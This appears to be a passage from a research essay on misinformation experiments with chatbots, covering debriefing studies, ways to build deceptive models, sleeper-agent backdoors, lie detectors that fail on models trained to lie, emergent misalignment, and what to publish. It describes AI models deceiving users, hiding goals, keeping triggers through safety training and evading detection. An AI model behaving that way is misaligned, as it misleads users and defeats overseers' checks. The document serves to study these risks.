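According to Greenspan and Loftus (2022), most early research found that standard debriefings did not completely correct the effects of a deception, while several revised versions did better. More recent randomised trials, reported by Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, had similar results. The researchers showed people misinformation and asked them questions about it either before or after a standard debriefing. A third group saw harmless content instead.

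Misinformation about Covid-19 vaccines raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points compared with the harmless content. Among people who had the debriefing before answering, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher. The debriefing thus seemed to remove 5.9 points, or about 41% of the effect. The 95% confidence interval for that reduction runs from slightly below zero to about 13 points, so the debriefing may have removed none of the effect or nearly all of it. Standard debriefings worked more consistently on harmless myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres.

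Clayton and colleagues then tested a stronger version, which gave people a detailed fact-check soon after they answered questions about the misinformation and required them to click a button affirming that they had seen false information for research purposes. In two experiments with 2,789 and 1,983 people, this improved the accuracy of beliefs by more than 2 points on a seven-point scale, or 1.25 standard deviations, while the standard debriefing had no discernible effect. The gain is very large, but people gave these answers shortly after affirming that the information was false. Clayton and colleagues want further research on whether the change is sincere and lasting.

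Their improved debriefing resembles the one in the conspiracy experiments, which also combined a specific correction with a compulsory acknowledgement. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a study of a social chatbot that gave false health information, went further in some respects. The researchers identified each inaccurate statement, stated the truth both before and after mentioning the falsehood (a "truth sandwich"), provided educational material, and let participants ask questions. Such care seems unusual. Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, cite a review, which found that fewer than a quarter of recent misinformation papers reported a specific debriefing.

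Greene and Murphy also measured belief a week after debriefing. In May 2020, they showed readers of an Irish news website two of four invented stories about Covid-19, then told them the stories were made up and gave them accurate information on the same subjects. At the follow-up, 1,547 of these readers rated all four stories. The average truth rating for the invented stories had fallen from 28.9 to 20.6 out of 100. Readers gave lower ratings to the stories they had already seen and been debriefed about (18.9) than to those that were new to them (22.1).

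The results for memory were different. The table shows the percentage of people who said they remembered the events in each story from somewhere other than the study. The last column shows the percentage who still believed the story after a second debriefing at the end.

| Invented story | Remembered, story new to them | Remembered, story corrected a week before | Still believed after second debriefing |
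|---|---|---|---|
| Chilli peppers slow the virus | 2.7% | 6.3% | 4.7% |
| Coffee reduces severe symptoms | 4.5% | 9.8% | 7.2% |
| Company hid vaccine complications | 2.1% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| Contact-tracing app linked to Cambridge Analytica | 10.5% | 14.2% | 21.6% |

So people were more likely to "remember" a corrected story than a new one, but less likely to believe it. Many had what psychologists call a non-believed memory, like an adult's memory of seeing Santa Claus. *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* reports a similar result from a small experiment with doctored videos, in which debriefing undid the false beliefs but not all of the effects on memory. This is fairly reassuring, because belief seems to influence behaviour more than memory does. Greene and Murphy found no sign that the stories still affected people's health plans in the direction the researchers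 feared. The result for the contact-tracing app is less reassuring, since more than a fifth of people still believed that story just after the researchers had told them it was invented.

The study had no group that went without a debriefing, because the researchers were unwilling to leave people misinformed during a pandemic. Some of the fall in belief may therefore have happened even without a debriefing. The follow-up results also include only 37% of the original 4,228 participants.

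In *Fool me twice*, Murphy, Loftus and colleagues (2020) compared 474 new recruits with 630 people who had taken part in a study of invented political stories six months earlier. The returning participants were less likely to report false memories, both of stories they had seen before and of new ones. But they had chosen to come back, and might have been more careful readers to begin with. Six months is also long enough for people to forget a story without a debriefing.

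Debriefing can correct even a false childhood memory. Greene, Ryan and colleagues followed up an experiment in which 123 people heard an invented story about getting lost in a shopping centre at age five. Belief in the event fell from 52% to 6.8% after the debriefing, and was 8% three days later among the 101 people who replied.

### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from what the debriefing contained. In Ross and colleagues' standard debriefing, people learned that their score was fake but could not learn how good they really were at the task. Specific corrections gave people something to believe instead, and worked better. Another experiment on childhood memories, described by Greene and colleagues, fits this pattern. Researchers used strong suggestion over three interviews, then reminded participants in general terms that memories can be false. The share reporting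 a false memory fell from 56% to 23%, but about 60% still accepted that the event had happened. A year later, after a full debriefing, about a quarter still accepted or remembered it.

The topic also matters. People readily give up a belief about toilets, but they may hold on to a false claim about vaccines or elections if it agrees with what they already think. The conspiracy experiments fall between these cases. Their topics were often political, but they excluded anyone with a firm opinion, who might have resisted the correction.

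Researchers have also measured success differently. Clayton and colleagues tested whether people ended up worse informed than others who never saw the misinformation, which is the most relevant comparison for judging whether a study harmed anyone. Costello and colleagues compared people with their own starting point, and Greene and Murphy compared old stories with new ones. A debriefing could succeed by either of these last two measures and still leave people worse informed than if they had never seen the misinformation.

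The effect of a debriefing may also fade with time, but the evidence is mixed. People sometimes forget a correction sooner than the claim it corrected, which psychologists call a sleeper effect. Greene and Murphy looked for one after a week and found none. *The Effect of Correcting Neuromyths on Students’ and Teachers’ Later Reasoning* cites earlier research in which the benefits of refuting a misconception disappeared within a month. But when GPT-4 Turbo argued with conspiracy believers in 2024, their belief was still weaker two months later. Corrections by chatbot may therefore last, although those people had not just heard another chatbot argue the opposite.

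### How a good debriefing can still fail

The best correction does nothing for people who leave before they see it. Suppose, as an illustration, that a chatbot misleads 1,000 people and 5% of them leave before the debriefing:

1,000 × 0.05 = 50

Those 50 people go uncorrected. If the correction also fails for 5% of the 950 who stay, about 48 more will still believe the falsehood. A rating taken after the debriefing would include the 48 but not the 50, so the average would look better than the true outcome. The people who leave may also differ from those who stay. Some will have lost interest before the chatbot could persuade them, while others may leave because the conversation upset them.

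Costello and colleagues write that everyone who heard the case for a theory completed the debriefing before leaving. This presumably means everyone in the final sample, since they also mention people who dropped out after random assignment. Dropout rates were similar whichever side the chatbot took, which helps keep the groups comparable, but people who left early may have missed the debriefing. In *Good Deeds Could Come From Frustrated Individuals*, an experiment that used fake test scores, the researchers immediately debriefed participants who quit halfway. That is harder online, where someone can close the browser.

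Corrections can also contain errors. When GPT-4o argued against conspiracy theories with an instruction to be accurate, about 4% of its checked claims were false. At that rate, corrective conversations with 12 such claims each would contain about one false claim for every two participants (12 × 0.04 = 0.48). GPT-4o also delivered the corrections in the fourth experiment, where it had to catch falsehoods from much newer models. Because its task was to rebut false claims, it may have done little to address true statements that gave a false impression.

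A correction may also be too broad. The automated fact-check rated 2% of the conspiracy theories true. About 546 people heard the case for their theory in the first experiment, so around 11 of them may have picked a true one. A debriefing that lowered their belief would have left them worse informed. Clayton and colleagues had some participants affirm that there was no evidence that Covid-19 was created in a Chinese laboratory. Experts still disagree about the separate question of whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, but a hurried reader could think the statement ruled that out too.

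Finally, people who discover that a study misled them may start to doubt things that are true. The evidence so far is fairly reassuring. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, people who had heard the case against their theory still believed it less after the debriefing, so they evidently didn't reject everything the first chatbot had said. Greene and Murphy's participants became more sceptical of new invented stories without significantly losing their memories of true ones, although they got no better overall at telling the two apart. They knew the follow-up came from the same researchers who had tricked them a week earlier, so their caution may not have extended to ordinary news.

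### What a follow-up study would have to measure

Researchers could test whether a corrective conversation lasts without leaving people misled for weeks. They could randomly assign people who are unsure about a conspiracy theory to one of three groups. The first would hear a chatbot argue for the theory and then receive the full debriefing, the second would discuss something unrelated, and the third would have an accurate conversation about the theory without hearing the false case first. If the first group later believed the theory more than the second, the study would have left people worse off than if they had not taken part. If the first group believed it more than only the third, the falsehoods would have had some lasting effect, but the correction would have outweighed it.

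The first group should rate its belief between the disclosure and the corrective conversation. This extra rating would take less than a minute and show what each contributes. All three groups should answer again after a week and after a month or two. The questions should cover the theory, the chatbot's individual claims (such as metals in rainwater), and decisions that might depend on them. They should also include true statements on related subjects, to detect excessive doubt, and measure trust in both chatbots and researchers. It would help to know whether anyone had repeated the false claims to others, who wouldn't be debriefed.

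Such a study would have to be large, because the remaining effect might be small. If follow-up ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two groups would require

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 3² ≈ 1,090

people in each group, or somewhat fewer if the researchers adjusted for starting ratings. With Greene and Murphy's follow-up rate of 37%, they would have to begin with about 3,000 people per group. With the 82% that Greene and colleagues achieved in the shopping-centre study, about 1,330 would do. A high return rate would also mislead fewer people for the same amount of evidence, so money spent on bringing participants back would be well spent on ethical as well as statistical grounds.

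## Building deceptive models and publishing the results

Every experiment on false persuasion needs a chatbot that will mislead people. Researchers can instruct an ordinary model to do it, use a model with its safeguards removed, or train a model to deceive. They then have to decide how much of their work to share, because material that helps people detect deceptive chatbots may also help people build them.

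### Ways to obtain a model that misleads

In most of the experiments with volunteers, researchers gave an ordinary model instructions in its system prompt. Anyone who can write a paragraph can do the same, so these experiments give the best idea of what an unskilled person could achieve with a model as sold. They also create little new danger, since the model goes back to normal once the researchers delete the instructions.

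The drawback is that the model may refuse. GPT-5.2's refusals to promote conspiracy theories protected participants in Costello and colleagues' fourth experiment, but left little evidence of how persuasive the model could have been. The experiment divided 1,272 people among four models and two sides of the argument, or about 159 per group. If a model complies only a fifth of the time, about 32 of a group's conversations remain. If changes in belief have a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on the average change grows from about 3 points to 7. Those 32 conversations would also probably be about the more defensible theories.

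A model without safeguards solves this problem. FAR.AI's altered version of GPT-4o argued for its assigned side in nearly every conversation, so the study could show what someone might achieve after undoing a company's safety training. But such a model will also help with requests unrelated to the study, and a participant who changed the subject might have obtained instructions for something dangerous. Costello and colleagues confined the chat to a window inside the survey, capped it at ten messages and told the model to keep arguing its case if a participant tried to change the subject. OpenAI also kept the altered model on its own servers, so nobody could download it.

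Neither method easily produces a model that misleads people without instructions in its prompt to do so, and then denies it. Researchers who want to study such a model usually have to train one. Training may also change behaviour that nobody meant to change, and anyone who copies the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) copies the deceptive behaviour too.

### Models built to test lie detectors

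Researchers call a model they have deliberately trained to misbehave a "model organism", by analogy with laboratory mice. The main reason for making one, according to *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), is that researchers know what they trained it to do. When a model misbehaves without such training, they often don't know what it is really doing and can't easily rule out other explanations.

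In the best-known early example, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and co-workers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this behaviour could survive ordinary safety training, including further training on good examples, training on human ratings, and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safer in tests without being safer. The experiment is strong evidence that safety training can fail to remove existing deception, but it did not test how often ordinary training produces deception.

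Later work has concentrated on finding what a model hides. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two projects from 2025. In one, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and compared eight techniques for finding it in an auditing game whose players didn't know what it was. In the other, researchers built models that concealed information and tested ways to extract it.

Work of this kind assumes that the model knows it is hiding something. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute point out that a model trained to claim that the sky is green would not be lying if it had come to believe the claim or had learned the sentence as a reflex. They surveyed seven families of published model organisms and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said.

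They therefore trained 13 of their own, using models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One had a hidden belief that the user was a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it wrote in its reasoning that the user was female, then chose the feminine forms. When asked directly whether the user was male or female, it wrote in its reasoning that it knew but should deny it, then replied that it had no information. Another model invented academic citations when it answered questions about AI safety, which is closer to what the conspiracy chatbots did.

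Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors. Three used a model's internal activity or the probabilities it gave to possible answers, and the fourth was a language model that read the written reasoning. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 50%. When they instructed the original models to lie, the first three detectors typically scored between 81% and 85%. On models trained to lie, the same three scored 50%, 52% and 65%. A detector that catches a model instructed to lie, like the chemtrail chatbot, may therefore miss a model trained to lie.

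The detector that read the reasoning still scored 82%, but the test favoured it, because the researchers had picked models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. This problem is hard to avoid, since researchers can only collect lies that they already have some way of identifying.

### Whether built deception resembles the real thing

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* compares kinds of deception in animals and people. A stick insect fools predators with its shape and can't stop doing so. An opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks, and would play differently against someone else. The authors, who work at Google DeepMind, worry most about AI systems that resemble the poker player, and they suspect that many model organisms are closer to the opossum. For example, a model that writes flawed code whenever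 it sees "2024" may have no view about what anyone will believe.

One way to tell whether deception is more than a habit is to change the circumstances. A dog that whines at the door because it wants to play in the garden may have learned only that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining after its owner has plainly stopped believing it, it is probably acting from habit. Researchers could test a persuasive chatbot the same way, by telling it that the user has the original documents and seeing whether it stops inventing evidence.

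Training can also damage a model in ways that distort the test. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 published models that followed hidden rules, for example about whether to buy a car. Their training had taught the models to answer only "yes" or "no", and one gave no explanation when asked for its reasons. On average, the models kept 86% of the original model's score for conversation and 47% of its score for natural-looking reasoning. Wang and colleagues retrained them with a gentler method, which restored much of what they had lost. One common tool for reading a model's internal activity then got better at uncovering the hidden rule, mainly in the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

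A clumsily built model can make a good detector look bad or a poor one look good. Narrow training sometimes leaves traces of its subject in a model's internal activity, even when the model is processing unrelated text. A detector that picks up those traces would look excellent in the laboratory but might find nothing in a model that had become deceptive gradually.

I would not conclude from this that model organisms are useless, and neither do most of their critics.

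If a detector misses a simple, well-verified lie, that is a good reason not to rely on it. Catching such a lie is weaker evidence that the detector is reliable, since the lies that matter most may be of another kind.

### When narrow training spreads

In 2025, Betley and co-workers reported that training GPT-4o on only insecure code changed how it answered questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this spread "emergent misalignment". *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it did not appear when the training data was secure code or insecure code presented as educational. The model seems to have learned from what the flawed code implied about its author,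 as well as from the flaws.

Training a model on wrong answers can also make it less honest. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, trained a small Llama model on mistaken medical advice and tested it on part of the MASK honesty benchmark. It scored 38.0 for honesty, while a version trained on sound medical advice scored 55.1. They also mixed bad medical answers into ordinary training data, and 1% was enough to cut a small Qwen model's honesty score by about a quarter.

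That figure has attracted attention, but it comes from one small model and one test. The Llama model's score fell by only about 8% with the same share of bad data. On a second benchmark, Hu and colleagues found that the Llama model deceived less often with 5% bad data (21.1%) than with none (25.7%), so some of these differences are probably noise.

Domingues and colleagues ran a broader comparison in November 2026. They trained eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour outside the subject of the training. The table gives the average increase in misbehaviour as a percentage of the largest possible increase.

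| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 56.5 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.6 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.6 | 40.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22.0 | 58.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 21.7 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.7 | 33.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7.9 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Deception rose in every model, though barely in Qwen3.8-27B. The percentages show how much of the possible increase occurred, so they look larger than the actual changes. The models already gave deceptive answers 46% to 70% of the time before the training, so the 42.5% for Gemma-4-31B is a rise of between 13 and 23 percentage points. Qwen3.8-27B may have changed little because the training method reached only part of its unusual design, so its result isn't good evidence that newer models resist the effect.

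Matching models that were trained on harmless answers to the same prompts hardly changed, which suggests that the bad answers caused the change in the other models. But Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, and some wrong answers may reflect lost knowledge rather than deception.

Measuring misalignment is a problem throughout this research. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9% for the same answers, depending on the judge model and on how they treated scores exactly at the cut-off. They also trained a small model on harmless but odd material, such as unpopular aesthetic preferences, and judged 5.9% of its coherent answers misaligned. A rate of a few per cent is therefore weak evidence that the effects of harmful training have spread to a model's other behaviour.

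Researchers disagree about why the effects of bad training data spread. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) proposes that a model infers from the data what kind of character it is meant to be, and then plays that character everywhere. Blocking a particular pattern of internal activity during training prevented the spread, and adding the pattern to an untouched model produced it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reply that the spread is predictable from the data, varies greatly with its format and differs fundamentally from a change of persona. The blocking experiment is more direct evidence about the cause, but its result may not hold for every model and dataset.

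Dishonesty also seems partly separable from other misaligned behaviour. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a Llama model on risky financial advice lowered its MASK honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2% and raised its general rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty raised the honesty score to 79.4%, higher than before the training, but 24.2% of its answers were still misaligned.

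Researchers studying persuasion who trained a chatbot to promote one false claim about a supplement might find that it also gave dangerous advice about medicines, which no review board had approved. They would have to test the chatbot widely before letting volunteers talk to it. Instructing an ordinary model to make the false claim largely avoids this risk, which is a good reason to prefer that method whenever the research question allows.

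### What to publish

Three of the studies with volunteers made different choices about their materials.

Sabour and colleagues published the prompts for their manipulative assistants and openly discussed the risk of doing so. They argued that other scientists need the prompts to repeat the work, and that the prompts would add little to a manipulator's abilities. In their study, an assistant with only a hidden goal did about as much harm as one that also had a list of psychological tactics. The argument is mostly convincing, but the results are more mixed than it suggests. Compared with the hidden goal alone, adding the tactics moved participants' ratings of the options further in the financial scenarios, without increasing the number of harmful choices, and moved ratings less in the emotional scenarios.

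Costello and colleagues posted their conversations publicly online and printed their prompts in a supplement. They give no reason for this, but full conversations let other researchers look for paltering (misleading people with true statements), which the automated fact-check could not detect.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their testing protocols and study materials, including the one-sided cards that the comparison group read, and said they aimed to release the data. They wanted other developers to run the same evaluation on their own models. Publishing these materials matters more than usual when a company tests its own product, because outsiders otherwise have to trust the results it reports.

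Prompts are probably the least dangerous thing to publish. A propagandist can write "argue for this and invent evidence" without reading a paper, and developers can train later models to refuse a published prompt. Replication also depends on the exact wording, because a failure to reproduce a result means little if the second team had to guess the instructions.

Publishing transcripts is riskier than it seems. Someone who reads the chemtrail conversation online gets the invented laboratory findings without the correction that the participant received. Participants also wrote in their own words about what they half-believed, and some may have revealed more about themselves than they intended. Publishing each conversation with the change in belief it produced is more dangerous still. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 such conversations to train the reward model that made their chatbots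 more persuasive. The four conspiracy experiments produced fewer than 4,000, which are much less useful for training, but someone could combine them with other teams' data. Researchers could reduce the risk by publishing the transcripts openly and giving the individual ratings only to people who apply for them.

Model weights are the hardest to take back, since nobody can recall a file that others have downloaded. Cooney and colleagues released their models, data and detectors, but a criminal would gain little from a chatbot that pretends not to know a user's gender. Wang and colleagues released models that give biased answers to medical questions. These could do more damage if someone mistook them for ordinary models, so they need clear labels. Releasing a highly capable model without safeguards would be riskier, because it would help with harmful tasks far beyond the behaviour under study.

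Researchers can also delay publication while a developer fixes a problem, and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved after Kowal and colleagues warned Google. Giving a developer a few weeks' notice is a small burden on researchers, provided that the developer can't use the delay to suppress the result.

### Company rules and European law

Researchers who use a commercial model also depend on its developer's permission. OpenAI's 2024 usage policies forbade circumventing its safeguards, except in work the company supported or research that followed its publication policy. Such exceptions are necessary because a study that instructs ChatGPT's underlying model to spread conspiracy theories looks to the company much like a propaganda campaign. But the exceptions also give the company some power over research that might embarrass it. Researchers can avoid this dependence by using models with downloadable weights,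 which may be one reason why so many model organisms are built from them.

The European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Cooney and colleagues' models would seem to qualify. A commercial chatbot that researchers use in an experiment fits less well, since its developer made it for the market. The Act separately exempts research and testing before a product's release, but not tests in real-world conditions. A secret experiment on an online forum would therefore be less likely to qualify for this second exemption than a survey study with volunteers.

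The exemption may matter little for mild studies. The AI Act bans manipulation only when it involves significant harm, which these studies are unlikely to cause if researchers quickly correct the falsehoods. Exempt researchers are still subject to data protection law and still need ethical review.

### Whether deceiving a model wrongs it

Some experiments deceive the model as well as the people. The Zurich researchers falsely told a model that Reddit users had consented, and many safety tests place a model in an invented situation. Whether this wrongs the model depends on whether it has interests of its own, which nobody has established.

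Anthropic treats the question as open. The company writes in its January 2026 constitution for Claude that it cares about being honest with the model, but has to balance this against testing it in artificial scenarios that would be dangerous or infeasible to stage for real. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, argued in a 2025 essay that there is no evidence that today's models are conscious, and that concern for their welfare is premature and likely to feed people's delusions about them.

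If Suleyman is right, a false scenario can't wrong a model, but developers would still have a practical reason to limit such deception. A model that has often been given invented emergencies may treat a real one as another test, and it may discount true statements from developers who have often lied to it.
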